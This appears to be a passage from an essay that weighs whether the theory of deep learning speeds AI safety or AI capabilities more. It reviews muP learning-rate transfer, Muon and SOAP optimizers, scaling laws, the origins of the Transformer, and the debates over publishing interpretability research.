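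Theorists thus took about seven years to get from the random-label experiment to an informative guarantee for a language model, although the underlying mathematics dates from the 1980s and 1990s. Engineers had no reason to wait for the guarantee, because it is available only after the model is trained, and testing does the same job better. A million fresh, independent test examples are enough to estimate an error rate to within 0.16 percentage points with 99% confidence. The new bounds offer part of an explanation, and they apply only to text from the same source as the training data.

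### Computer vision and the bitter lesson

Some safety researchers conclude from this kind of record that because proofs have done so little to make AI capable, they are unlikely to make it safe. Their main example is computer vision. In the 1980s, many researchers treated vision as applied mathematics, using geometry, probability and control theory to work out how a scene produces an image. They had largely finished the geometry by the end of the 1990s, but programs still could not reliably recognize everyday objects. Reliable recognition came with large collections of labelled images and, in the 2010s, deep learning, which needed hardly any of the geometry. Researchers made progress by agreeing on a score and trying things until it went up. They adopted residual connections, which let information bypass some of a network's layers, because scores improved, and they still disagree about why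 the connections help.

The geometry was useful for other tasks, such as reconstructing a building from photographs, but it was the wrong tool for recognizing a cat. The mathematicians of the 1980s could not easily have known that.

The same researchers also argue that new methods in machine learning tend to replace old ones, which would be a problem even for a good theory. Someone who worried about AI safety in the late 2000s could hardly have invented a technique that would still be in use today, whereas a good dataset or a group of well-trained students might have lasted. A theory of today's networks could become obsolete in the same way, though the risk is smaller if the theory is more general. The bound on a finite list of rules applies to any learning program, but a law fitted to one architecture might not apply to its successors.

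Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with rewards), drew a related conclusion in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". Over seventy years, AI researchers kept building their own knowledge into their programs, such as chess strategy or how the vocal tract forms sounds. This helped for a while, but then general methods that could use more computing power, mainly search and learning, overtook those programs.

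Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" argues against building human knowledge of particular tasks into programs, though people also cite it against theory. In speech recognition, one of the essay's own examples, the winning programs used hidden Markov models, a statistical method with well-developed mathematics. A theory of how learning improves with computation and data would be compatible with the essay's lesson. The essay does undermine the hope of replacing large networks with something that people design and understand piece by piece.

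Critics of the argument from computer vision reply that a method's success at raising scores is not evidence that it will find dangers the scores don't measure. They want to know why residual connections work so that people can tell what else such a network might do. They add that theorists have predicted some failures before anyone saw them in real systems. Theory also shaped machine learning for decades, until deep learning outperformed the methods based on it. People who want systems they can analyse may therefore have to accept weaker ones, which would be hard to impose on companies that compete on performance.

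One defender of the experimental approach concedes that its record with capabilities would be irrelevant if trial and error could never make AI safe, but thinks that it can. The one-chance argument matters here because the history of computer vision is a reasonable guide to safety work only if developers also get second chances in safety work.

### Deep learning theory in 2026

Much more theory exists now than when LeCun and Rahimi argued. But Simon and colleagues, who want to build a science of deep learning, concede that "theory plays little role in the day-to-day practice". They add that large language models have arguably deepened the mysteries. Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *Position*, complains that theorists prove results in idealized settings and rarely derive predictions that anyone could check on a real model.

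The neural tangent kernel, which Diaz-Rodriguez counts among the better examples, shows both the value and the limits of such idealizations. If a network is infinitely wide and its weights are scaled in a certain way, the features it uses to describe its input stay fixed during training, and training becomes simple enough to solve. Real networks follow this solution early in training, and wider ones follow it more closely. The networks depart from it as their features start to change, so the theory doesn't cover the feature learning that most tasks require.

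Some critics infer that theorists are studying the wrong thing. They argue that if so much sophisticated mathematics cannot explain the leading language models, the important complexity probably lies in the data rather than the training process. Others doubt that a theory of data would do any better, because what a system learns also depends on the learner. The random-label experiments support both sides. Changing only the labels cut one network's accuracy on new images from 86% to chance, so the data matter a great deal. But a simple network with one hidden layer and 1.2 million weights reached only about 51% with the true labels, so the architecture matters too.

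Simon and colleagues agree that both theories are necessary. Cagnetta and colleagues' law, which uses the statistics of a model's training text to predict how fast the model improves, is a small example of combining them. One complaint is that equations for individual weights miss what matters about a model, which is its behaviour. Simon and colleagues reply that people can study networks at several levels, as they study living things through physics, biology and psychology. This is a modest answer, because safety depends mostly on the levels furthest from the physics.

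Others object that competent people have searched for a theory for decades and not found one. Simon and colleagues answer that the systems most worth explaining are only a few years old. Some regularities, such as the growing similarity between the internal representations of different models, appeared only as models got larger. Researchers can now test ideas quickly by experiment, and physicists and neuroscientists have joined the field. Major sciences have also usually taken decades to develop.

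These points explain why there is no theory yet, but they are weak evidence that one will come soon. Simon and colleagues list ten open problems that they expect learning mechanics to solve within the next decade. Even if they are right, the solutions could come too late for the systems that matter most.

Their remaining answer is that theories of a large language model's parts are already useful, even though they expect that explaining the whole model from first principles will take a long time. Their examples include scaling laws and rules for choosing a large network's learning rate from experiments on small ones. Scaling laws are weak evidence for this because engineers found them without a theory. The learning-rate rules are stronger evidence because they came out of a mathematical analysis of very wide networks, although critics think that experiments or a much simpler model could have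 produced them. So far, these rules have helped mainly by making large models cheaper to train.

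## The case that theory speeds capabilities as much as safety

Some people who worry about AI expect theory in general to help capabilities, as the learning-rate rules have. They accept that theory could work and even arrive in time, but they think any company could use it to build stronger systems as easily as safety researchers could use it to check them.

### Differential development

*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) argues that it is difficult to stop a profitable technology. If many countries can build it without rare materials or large factories, a ban will probably be broken, and with the most dangerous technologies a single violation could be fatal. People have more influence over how fast different technologies arrive, and perhaps over their order. Bostrom therefore recommended "differential technological development", slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial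 ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. For example, vaccines and sensors should come before biological weapons. In Bostrom's view, an advance that helps attack and defence equally is neutral for security unless a responsible country makes it and gains a lead over its potential enemies.

In the same passage, Bostrom describes superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, as worth getting early, because people would have to face its dangers at some point anyway and it could help them with other risks. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon gave the idea its present use in *Intelligence Explosion* (2012). They extended it from technology to intellectual progress in general, and wanted AI safety work to outpace AI capabilities work so that the first superhuman systems would be safe. A theory of learning meets their standard only if it helps safety more than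 it helps capabilities.

### Why theory might fail the test

The mathematician Daniel Murfet studies singular learning theory because he hopes it will help with alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend. But he worries that it could also speed up capabilities. He cautions that it is not yet a theory of deep learning. If it became one, it might explain why a model's loss falls as a power of the amount of training data, and such an explanation "could increase scaling exponents".

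A small increase in the exponent that relates loss to the amount of training text would greatly reduce the text needed. For the simple stories that Cagnetta and colleagues studied, the exponent is 0.185, so halving the loss that more text can remove takes 2^(1/0.185), or about 42, times as much text. With a hypothetical exponent of 0.25, it would take 16 times as much. Halving that loss twice takes about 1,800 times as much text with the lower exponent and 256 times with the higher one. The saving grows with scale, from a factor of 2.6 for one halving to 7 for two, whereas most efficiency gains reduce the resources needed by a fixed factor.

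Knowing what sets an exponent doesn't necessarily let engineers change it. The exponent in Cagnetta and colleagues' law depends on the statistics of the text, so the obvious way to raise it is to use different text, which engineers were already doing without the law. Hoogland says that Phi-4, a model trained partly on machine-written data, has state-of-the-art scaling coefficients.

Hoogland's more general reason to expect theory to help both sides is that "alignment techniques are capability techniques" with different data. Developers make a model capable by training it to predict internet text, and they make it behave well by training it in the same way on examples of helpful answers. They reward it both for mathematics or programming solutions that pass an automatic check and for answers that people prefer. They also have models improve their own training data, either by checking solutions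 to coding problems or by applying a list of moral principles.

*SLT for AI Safety* (2025), a written version of this argument, argues that there is "essentially no difference" between the two sets of methods. The position paper *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) concludes that alignment requires a scientific understanding of how data shape a network's internal structure and its behaviour in new situations. Anyone with that understanding could choose data to improve either safety or capabilities. Hoogland hopes eventually to design data that give a model exactly the values and capabilities its makers want.

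Safety and capabilities research could use the same methods without gaining equally, however. In AXRP's *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024), a podcast interview, Murfet gives a possible reason, building on an argument by the safety researcher Nate Soares. Some patterns, such as arithmetic, explain so much of the world that a network may learn them deeply and keep them when conditions change. The good behaviour that developers add later may be learned less deeply and fail first. If so, capabilities are already robust without any theory, and a way to measure how deeply a network has learned a pattern would mostly help safety. But Murfet called this a motivating story without much support yet, and he had only ideas for how to measure that depth.

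Safety work can also speed up capabilities by making systems fit to sell. Nobody would buy a household robot that sometimes injures children. If a theory removed the common failures but not the rare catastrophic ones, companies would release powerful systems sooner, and the remaining danger would be harder to see.

### Which side is short of theory

Daniel Filan, who interviewed Murfet for AXRP, suggested asking whether a lack of theory is holding back safety or capabilities. If it is holding back only safety, then theory is very valuable. If it is holding back only capabilities, people who fear AI should want less theory. If it is holding back both, or neither, the answer depends on how much theory speeds up each.

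Murfet suspects that only safety is stuck. He said in an interview that capabilities had needed "essentially no theory" and that alignment had not gained much from experiments. He thinks deep learning succeeded because it was in some sense easy, so its success does not show that the same approach will work for alignment. He would reconsider if experimental work at the big companies began to solve the core problems of alignment while capabilities stalled. Capabilities have kept improving quickly since the interview, which supports his judgement that they are not stuck. His judgement about safety is harder to check, because researchers do not agree on what would count as solving a core problem.

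Murfet thinks theory research is probably harmful on balance if trial and error is going to stall before anyone builds artificial general intelligence, because theory could remove the obstacle. He compares theory to thermodynamics, which engineers did not need for trains but probably did need for rockets. He expects trial and error to continue without such a stall, and concludes that "we have to take some risks".

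Capability teams also have easy substitutes for theory, such as adding data and computing power, trying many variations, or fitting a curve to some small training runs. A commenter on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a forum post about research with unintended effects on capabilities, argued that a new way to do something may add nothing if people already know several, but could be hugely valuable if they know none. Another commenter drew the opposite conclusion, arguing that because capabilities work is easier, more people do it, and they are more likely to pick up any new finding and use it. Both effects are real, since a large field finds more uses for an idea but depends less on any particular one.

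Another reply is that theory may become useful to safety sooner than to capabilities. To improve a leading model, an idea has to beat methods that many engineers have already tuned. But a partial theory might be enough to show that a safety test is misleading, just as qualitative knowledge of cast iron was enough to discredit a water test on a boiler. This is plausible, but the learning-rate rules are a counterexample because they helped capabilities first.

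### Whether to publish

In 2023 safety researchers argued about whether publishing work on mechanistic interpretability would speed up capabilities. This field tries to work out from a network's weights and internal activity what algorithm it has learned. Much of the work is experimental rather than mathematical, but Stephen Casper, who gave an opinion in *Should We Publish Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, noted that the worry applies to basic insights about machine learning in general. The post itself recommends showing work with high potential to advance capabilities to a few trusted people first, and publishing the rest widely.

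A contributor who signed as Lucius argued that to align a language model, people would probably have to understand such models well enough to write one as good as GPT-2, a model from 2019, by hand. Lucius thinks anyone who understood that much could probably also build far better models, because engineers found today's designs largely by guesswork. By this reasoning, interpretability's lack of harm so far is not reassuring, because it only shows that the field has not yet understood enough to help either safety or capabilities. In a comment on the post, Lucius called neural network theory "all one tech tree" and compared it with quantum mechanics, which does not split into separate branches for reactors and bombs.

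Casper was less sure that the benefits go together. Many techniques that make a network easier to interpret also make it perform worse, so companies have little use for them. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda thought that choosing the right research matters more than deciding whether to publish it, and that trying to track every indirect effect would paralyse the field.

H3, a design from December 2022, was one of the cases that set off the debate. It replaces most of a language model's attention, the mechanism by which each token draws on earlier ones. The computation for attention grows as n² with the length n of the text, while H3's grows as n log n. Going from 1,000 tokens to 100,000 therefore multiplies attention's computation by 10,000 and H3's by about 167. H3's developers credited interpretability research at the AI company Anthropic, which had found parts of language models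 that look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. The developers tested whether H3 could do the same.

Mamba, a later design that builds on H3, has gone into commercial language models, usually alongside attention. One commenter on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* had dismissed H3 because no gain of this kind had lasted as models grew, which now looks too confident. It is unclear how much credit interpretability deserves. H3 also grew out of HiPPO, a mathematical method for summarizing a long sequence with polynomials, so the case is at least as relevant to theory as to interpretability.

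*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* credits the study of attention's oddities, such as tokens that attract attention regardless of their meaning, with "numerous fundamental improvements". This is good evidence that understanding helps capabilities. Because much of that study was informal and relied on intuition, it is weaker evidence that mathematics helps them.

Opponents of secrecy replied that it would slow safety more than capabilities. Safety researchers are few, and many work in universities or small organizations, so they rely on publications to build on each other's results, while a large company can do more of this internally. Soares wanted a large community whose members shared results freely with each other but with no one else, though he thought this would take "magic coordination powers". Another supporter of secrecy, asked how trusted groups could share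 results, had no ready answer except to keep them within a single research group. An academic added that colleagues would publish something regardless, and that it might as well be interpretability.

The writer 1a3orn, whom a commenter quoted, argued that interpretability will consist largely of software tools, which improve because thousands of people use them and complain about them. 1a3orn would accept capabilities being six months further ahead in five years if everyone could by then inspect their models fairly easily. But 1a3orn also granted that secrecy would do less harm if interpretability depended on one big insight. Mathematical theory is closer to that kind of insight, so this argument for openness is weaker for a theorem than for a software package.

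### A model with assumed numbers

A small model shows how these disagreements fit together. All its numbers are invented. Suppose that, without theory, dangerous capabilities are 10 years away and the means to make them safe are 12 years away. Theory divides the first time by a and the second by b. Safety's margin is the time until capabilities arrive minus the time until safety is ready:

margin = 10/a − 12/b.

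A positive margin means that safety is ready first.

| a | b | Capabilities arrive (years) | Safety is ready (years) | Margin (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no theory) | 1 (no theory) | 10.0 | 12.0 | −2.0 |
| 1.2 | 1.5 | 8.3 | 8.0 | +0.3 |
| 1.5 | 1.2 | 6.7 | 10.0 | −3.3 |
| 1.2 | 1.2 | 8.3 | 10.0 | −1.7 |

Safety is ready first only if b is more than 1.2 times a. When both are 1.2, safety still finishes after capabilities, but the gap is slightly smaller because the same proportional speed-up saves more years on the longer job. Capabilities also arrive 1.7 years sooner.

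Keeping theory secret changes both a and b. If it lowers a from 1.2 to 1.1 and b from 1.5 to 1.2, the margin falls from +0.3 to −0.9, so secrecy would be a mistake even though it delays capabilities. Secrecy would help if it lowered only a.

Murfet's plateau changes the starting point. If capabilities would take 30 years without theory, safety would have a margin of 18 years. A theory that made capabilities research 3 times as fast (a = 3) and safety research 1.5 times as fast (b = 1.5) would cut that margin to 2 years.

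So far the model has assumed that theory helps immediately. Now let both sides work at their ordinary speed for D years and get the speed-up only on the work that remains. For delays of up to 10 years,

margin = (10 − D)/a − (12 − D)/b.

With a = 1.2 and b = 1.5, the margin falls to zero at a delay of two years and to −0.5 at five years. Safety is ready first only if b/a exceeds (12 − D)/(10 − D), which is 1.4 for a five-year delay and 3 for a nine-year delay. If the delay is longer than 10 years, capabilities arrive before theory does, and no value of b can make safety ready in time. Theory could still shorten the dangerous period that follows, but only if it arrived before year 12.

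Theory may take longer to help one side than the other. Suppose a and b are both 1.5. If theory starts helping both sides after two years, the margin is −1.3 years. If it starts helping safety after two years but capabilities only after six, both finish after 8.7 years and the margin is zero. Helping safety earlier can therefore close the gap even when a and b are equal.

The model also treats the two times as independent, which they may not be. *Anti-Slop Interventions?* considers the suggestion that the most likely route to disaster is AI "slop", meaning plausible but poor work, rather than deliberate deception. If people come to rely on AI systems for safety research, making those systems more accurate advances both capabilities and safety, so b increases with a.

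The dispute therefore depends on the sizes of a and b and the length of the delay. Murfet's judgement that capabilities need no theory implies that a is close to 1. Lucius expects a and b to rise together, so research with a large b and a small a would be hard to find. LeCun's view that theory follows practice implies a long delay, in which case a and b hardly matter. Researchers can try to estimate a from the computation that theoretical ideas have saved, and the delay from the dates when older theories reached practice. Estimating b is harder because safety progress has no agreed measure.

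## What theory has added to AI capabilities so far

The best candidates for theoretical ideas that have saved computation in language modelling are a rule for setting learning rates, a family of training algorithms, and the scaling laws that relate a model's loss to its size and data. Theorists worked out the learning-rate rule before anyone used it. The algorithms came partly from theory and partly from trial and error, and the scaling laws began as curves fitted to experiments.

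### A learning rate that works at any width

A network's width is how many numbers each layer passes to the next. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Tensor Programs V*, trained image classifiers with widths from 256 to 8,192 and found that the best learning rate shifted by roughly a factor of ten. The widest network performed very badly at the narrowest one's best rate. This is a problem for developers who choose a large model's settings by testing small ones.

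The cause is visible in a network small enough to work out by hand. It has one input number x and a hidden layer of width n. The first layer multiplies x by the weights u₁, …, uₙ. The second multiplies the results by v₁, …, vₙ and adds them up, so the output is (u·v)x, where u·v stands for u₁v₁ + … + uₙvₙ. In the standard setup, each u starts out at about 1 and each v at about 1/√n, with random signs, which makes u·v about 1 at any width. The first step of gradient descent adds θv to u and θu to v, where θ depends on the learning rate and the network's error. The output becomes

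(u·v + θ u·u + θ v·v + θ² u·v) x.

The problem comes from u·u, which is about n because it is a sum of n squares of about 1 each. The first step therefore moves the output 32 times as far at width 8,192 as at width 256. Dividing the learning rate by n would fix this, but then the first layer's weights would hardly move, and a wide network would stop learning new features, as in the neural tangent kernel limit.

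The solution starts each v at about 1/n, multiplies the first layer's learning rate by n, and divides the second layer's by n. The first step then adds nθv to u and θu/n to v, which changes the output by (nθ(v·v) + θ(u·u)/n)x. Since v·v is now about 1/n, this change is about 2θx at any width, and each weight in the first layer still moves by about θ. Yang and Hu had derived such rules for networks in general by working out which scalings keep training stable and let the network learn features as the width goes to infinity. They named the result maximal update parametrization, or muP. In the classifier experiment, the best learning rate for a muP network of width 128 was also the best at width 8,192.

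Yang and colleagues then tuned a language model with 40 million weights and copied its settings to one with 6.7 billion. The large model beat the published results of the GPT-3 model of the same size, and all the tuning took 7% as much compute as training it once. Training compute is roughly proportional to weights times tokens. According to *Scaling Diffusion Transformers Efficiently via μP* (2025), a trial used 6 billion tokens and the full run 300 billion, so one trial took about 1/8,400 as much compute as the full run. Trying five values for each of three settings at full size would take 125 full runs. Nobody would pay for that, so the realistic alternatives to muP are an educated guess or a rule fitted to smaller runs.

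muP is a clear theory-first technique. Simon and colleagues trace the idea to analyses of shallow networks in 2018, which theorists extended to networks of any depth by 2021. Cerebras-GPT, a family of open models, used it in 2023, so the lag to a first outside user was about five years. *YuLan-Mini* (2024), the technical report on another open model, describes using muP and names Cerebras-GPT and MiniCPM as typical users. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) describes the first use of muP to set up a large language model trained with one of the newer algorithms. The named users make fairly small models, which leaves open what the developers of the largest ones do.

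The theory also needed repairs. *u-μP* (2024) confirms an independent finding that plain μP does not carry learning rates over in a standard language-model setup. The original experiments used many passes over a small text and a constant learning rate, which made the transfer look better than it was. To restore transfer, *u-μP* removes the trainable weights from the layers that rescale a network's internal numbers and changes the weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Other researchers had suggested both changes after running experiments.

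The usual version of weight decay shrinks each weight by a fraction ηλ at each step, where η is the learning rate and λ is a constant. muP lowers η in wide networks, which also weakens the decay. The repaired version removes a fraction λ whatever the learning rate. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (2025) argues that this change is central to why learning-rate transfer works in practice. Simon and colleagues also concede that infinite-width analysis does not fully explain muP's success at the widths people use.

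The most direct challenge comes from Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* They worked with mixture-of-experts models, which use only a few of their parts for each token. After training models with 0.55 to 3 billion weights at a range of learning rates, they fitted a formula for the best rate:

η = 38.46 × N^(−0.222) × D^(−0.351),

where N is the number of weights and D the number of tokens. Doubling the model lowers the rate by 14%, and doubling the text lowers it by 22%. The team then trained models of 4 and 12 billion weights on 500 billion tokens, once with the fitted rate and once with settings transferred by muP from a 2-billion-weight model. The fitted rate gave better scores on tests of general knowledge in English and Chinese. Tuning the rate separately for each part of the network brought no further improvement, which counts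 against the idea that a single rate leaves some parts undertrained.

One team extended muP to an architecture the original theory did not cover. Their work shows that a developer who knew nothing about infinite-width theory could get a good learning rate by fitting a curve, though one case can't settle how much the theory added. The theory came first and saved computation, but its advantage over curve fitting may be small or even negative.

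### Algorithms that treat the weights as a matrix

An optimizer is the rule that turns a gradient into a change in the weights. AdamW, the standard optimizer for language models for most of the past decade, divides each weight's average gradient by the gradient's typical recent size, so weights with small gradients still move. It handles each weight separately, even though a layer's weights form a table, or matrix, that acts on a list of inputs at once.

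Suppose the gradient for a layer with two inputs and two outputs is a matrix with rows (5.05, 4.95) and (4.95, 5.05). It multiplies the input (1, 1) by 10 and the input (1, −1) by 0.1, so plain gradient descent changes the layer's response to (1, 1) a hundred times as much as its response to (1, −1). On its first step, AdamW in effect divides each entry by its own size, which leaves a matrix of four ones. That matrix doubles (1, 1) but maps (1, −1) to zero, so the layer's response to (1, −1) does not change. An orthogonalized update replaces the gradient with the nearest orthogonal matrix, which stretches every direction equally. Here that matrix has rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), so it changes the response to both inputs equally.

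Shampoo, an optimizer from 2018, comes close to this. For a gradient matrix G, it keeps running averages of GGᵀ and GᵀG, where Gᵀ is G with rows and columns swapped. It multiplies the gradient on the left by the inverse fourth root of the first average and on the right by the inverse fourth root of the second. Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026) point out in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* that if the averages contain only the current gradient, the result is exactly the orthogonalized update. A direction that G stretches by s appears in both products as s², whose inverse fourth root is 1/√s, so the update stretches that direction by s × 1/√s × 1/√s = 1.

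SOAP uses Shampoo's averages to choose better coordinates and then runs AdamW in them. Muon, which the programmer Keller Jordan described in a 2024 blog post, doesn't use Shampoo's averages. It keeps a running average of the gradient and orthogonalizes it by repeated matrix multiplication. In the simplest version, each step replaces every stretch s with 1.5s − 0.5s³, so repeating it takes 0.5 to 0.69, 0.87, 0.98 and then 0.999. Graphics chips do such multiplications very quickly.

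Muon came partly from theory. Shampoo grew out of convex optimization, the mathematics of bowl-shaped losses, and its convergence guarantee does not cover neural networks. Theorists had also studied orthogonalized updates before Muon, and some of them showed that AdamW and Muon both take the steepest step downhill, under different measures of a step's length. Much of the rest came from experiments. Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025), in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, found that adding weight decay to all of Muon's weights made a major difference, and Khona and colleagues found that certain layers still train better with AdamW. If Shampoo was the first clear statement of the idea, the idea took seven years to reach a leading model, Moonshot's Kimi K2 of 2025.

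Developers of new optimizers have often said that theirs are up to twice as fast as AdamW. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, a benchmark first posted in September 2025, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2026) traced many of these figures to a badly tuned AdamW. In a training recipe that several of those comparisons had used, changing only the learning rate made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million weights. A good rule for setting the learning rate can therefore speed up training as much as a new optimizer can. With every method carefully tuned, Muon and SOAP were still faster than AdamW, but their advantage shrank as models grew, from about 1.3 times on the smallest models to about 1.1 times on models with 1.2 billion weights.

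Semenov and colleagues trained 2,900 models for their benchmark and got a different ranking. AdEMAMix and MARS, which modify AdamW without using matrices, performed best at 720 million weights. In longer runs on small models, AdamW narrowed the gap with SOAP and Muon. Wen and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to batch size, the number of tokens a model processes before each update. Small batches give noisy gradients, which favours methods that average out the noise.

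*Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* (Volkova, Safaryan and colleagues, 2026) reports larger savings in training text from Muon and SOAP. But both optimizers do more computation per step, and most of their advantage disappeared when the team fitted running time instead of the amount of text.

| Benchmark and measure | Muon | SOAP |
|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues, text needed, 0.1 billion weights | 1.3 | 1.3 |
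| Wen and colleagues, text needed, 1.2 billion weights | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Volkova and colleagues, text needed, OLMo design | 2.08 | 2.57 |
| Volkova and colleagues, text needed, LLaMA design | 1.41 | 1.75 |
| Volkova and colleagues, running time, OLMo design | 1.01 | 1.44 |

All figures are factors relative to AdamW. In the running-time fit, Muon also behaved as if the model were 22% larger, so 1.01 understates its benefit. These running times depend heavily on the software and chips used.

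The evidence at the largest scale comes from Khona and colleagues at the chip company NVIDIA, who trained models of up to 72 billion weights on a trillion or more tokens. Muon reached a lower loss than AdamW, and its advantage grew with batch size. AdamW got worse as batches grew beyond 25 million tokens, while Muon and SOAP stayed stable at up to 100 million. Larger batches let more chips work in parallel, which can shorten a run. Test scores differed less than the loss did. On the 72-billion-weight model, Muon with double-sized batches averaged higher than AdamW on coding (63.5 against 59.0) but lower on mathematics (80.8 against 84.0). SOAP had to be fixed first, because its standard version used out-of-date averages. That version recovered from oscillations at 621 million weights but failed on a model with 8 billion.

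The advantage also seems to be small after pretraining. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) adapted existing models to customers' tasks and found that Muon gave a marginally lower loss than AdamW but no better quality on the tasks.

### Scaling laws, fitted and derived

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that a language model's loss falls as a power of its size, its training text and the computation that goes into it. A developer can use such laws to divide a budget. Training takes about 6ND operations for N weights and D tokens, so with a fixed budget a larger model must see less text. Kaplan's fit recommended spending most of any increase on size. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted

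L = 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28 + 1.69

and concluded that size and text should grow about equally, a rule now known as Chinchilla after the model they trained to test it. With ten times the computation, Kaplan's rule makes the model 5.4 times as large and gives it 1.9 times as much text. Chinchilla's rule multiplies both by about 3.2.

Kaplan's fit was wrong because the models were small, the parameter count left out the weights that represent individual tokens, and every run raised its learning rate to full strength over the same initial period, regardless of the run's length. Researchers found these causes by repeating the experiments, and no theorem had shown that the fit was wrong.

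How much theory has contributed to AI capabilities depends on whether scaling laws count as foundations. They are quantitative laws that people can use to predict how a model will perform, so they fit the definition even though they were fitted to data before anyone derived them. On that reading, foundations already guide the most expensive decisions in AI. If only derived laws count, theory has contributed almost nothing to those decisions, because the derivations came later and still can't predict the exponents in most realistic cases. The distinction matters for funding because Chinchilla took many training runs and careful curve-fitting, and it isn't clear that more money for mathematicians would have produced it sooner.

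Theory has since added a derivation by Volkova and colleagues, who consider gradient descent on a bowl-shaped loss with infinitely many directions, of which a model of finite size can use only some. The loss then splits into three parts that match the terms of Hoffmann's formula: one that no model can remove, one due to the directions the model cannot use, and one that training has not yet removed. But in the theory a faster optimizer changes the exponent, whereas in the law that the team fitted to real models it changes only a multiplying factor. To reconcile the two, they assume an extra conversion between theoretical and measured loss.

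### Which ideas made training more efficient

Anson Ho and colleagues compared hundreds of language models and estimated that better algorithms cut the computation needed to reach a given level of performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025, revised 2026), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find out which ideas were responsible.

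They began with ablations, removing one improvement at a time and measuring how many times as much computation the model then needed to reach the same loss. This ratio is the improvement's compute-equivalent gain. The test model had only 3.6 million weights and was a Transformer, the attention-based architecture of nearly all leading language models. Moving the step that rescales the network's internal numbers to an earlier point in each layer gave the largest gain, 1.87. Replacing plain gradient descent with AdamW gave a gain of 1.67, a better way of encoding word order gave 1.44, and a new nonlinear function called SwiGLU gave 1.17. Learning-rate schedules made almost no difference.

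These gains do not multiply. The older Transformer recipe differs from the modern one in four respects. Their separate gains multiply to a factor of 3.55, but replacing all four at once gained only a factor of 1.33. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it might do worse than it did in a Model T. All the tested improvements together, including the move from LSTMs, which read text one token at a time, to Transformers, gained a factor of 7.9. Including estimates from other work for better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens and mixtures of experts brings the total to about 76, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

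The team's explanation is that some gains grow with scale. They trained Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million weights and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million. After they subtracted the part of the loss that no model can remove, the rest fell in proportion to C^(−0.093) for modern Transformers and C^(−0.067) for LSTMs, where C is computation. To match a Transformer trained with computation C, an LSTM therefore needs computation proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or C^1.39. Each tenfold increase in the Transformer's computation multiplies its advantage by about 2.4.

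These curves give a total gain of 3,360-fold when extended to the budgets of 2023, about 1.3 × 10²² operations. The move from LSTMs to Transformers accounts for a factor of 352, Chinchilla's rule for 3.7, and everything else for about 2.6. On a logarithmic scale, the first two make up 88% of the total, and Transformers alone make up 72%. The original estimate of 22,000 is 6.5 times as large. The team may have left out some improvements, or the original estimate may be too high. Another researcher has argued that a bias in the method inflated that estimate about tenfold.

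The figure of 3,360 relies on a very long extrapolation, since the 2023 budget is about 65,000 times the roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ operations used to train the largest Transformer in the experiments. If the difference between the exponents is 25% smaller or larger, and the curves still pass through the losses measured at 10¹⁶ operations, the total becomes 485 or 35,860. LSTMs might also scale better with better tuning, since few people have studied how to train them at scale. The figure is therefore accurate only to within a factor of ten or so. In every variation the team tried, Transformers and Chinchilla's rule still provided most of the gain.

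A compute-equivalent gain also depends on the baseline. The efficiency of mixture-of-experts Transformers relative to LSTMs appears to grow by about 63% a year as compute budgets rise, but it stays at a factor of two relative to ordinary Transformers.

This accounting misses some of theory's contributions. It ends in 2023, before Muon and SOAP. The team tuned the learning rate for each kind of network, so the comparison can't show any benefit from muP. It also can't show the benefit of older mathematics such as backpropagation, because LSTMs and Transformers both depend on it. Computation for notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year, so an optimizer that gains a factor of 1.1 equals less than a month of that growth, and one that gains a factor of 2 equals about six months. Even a doubling is tiny beside the gain from Transformers, so an estimate of theory's share of the total depends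 mostly on how much theory contributed to the Transformer.

### Where the Transformer came from

Ashish Vaswani and colleagues, most of them at Google, introduced the Transformer in 2017 as a system for translation. Since 2014, researchers had been adding attention to translation networks that, like the LSTM, processed a sentence one token at a time. Vaswani's team kept attention but removed the sequential processing, so a computer could process all the tokens of a training sentence at once. They judged the Transformer by its translation scores and the computation needed to train it. They had no theorem showing that the Transformer's loss would fall faster with scale than an LSTM's.

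The Transformer's designers used some mathematics. To decide how much one token should draw on another, a Transformer multiplies two lists of d numbers entry by entry and adds up the products. For random lists the sum grows as √d, so the designers divided it by √d. muP divides by d instead, because training makes the lists resemble each other, and the sum then grows as d. In this case, theory improved a detail of an architecture that people were already using.

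The LSTM drew more on theory. In 1991 Sepp Hochreiter showed mathematically that in networks that read step by step, the training signal tends to shrink or grow exponentially as it travels back through earlier steps. He and Jürgen Schmidhuber designed the LSTM, published in 1997, to prevent this. It worked well for two decades, until a design that came largely from practice overtook it.

The largest known gain in efficiency owes little to theory, and the techniques that drew most on theory have brought much smaller gains. Theory could contribute more in future. The Transformer improved the scaling exponent, and Murfet fears that a successful theory could let developers make such changes deliberately. These improvements are hard to find by trial and error because they look modest in small experiments. In the small models of Gundlach and colleagues, the Transformer's advantage was a factor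 of about 8 to 29, compared with hundreds or more at the training scale of 2023. A theory that could predict exponents from an architecture's design would let developers find such improvements without paying for large training runs.

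## What theory has added to AI safety so far

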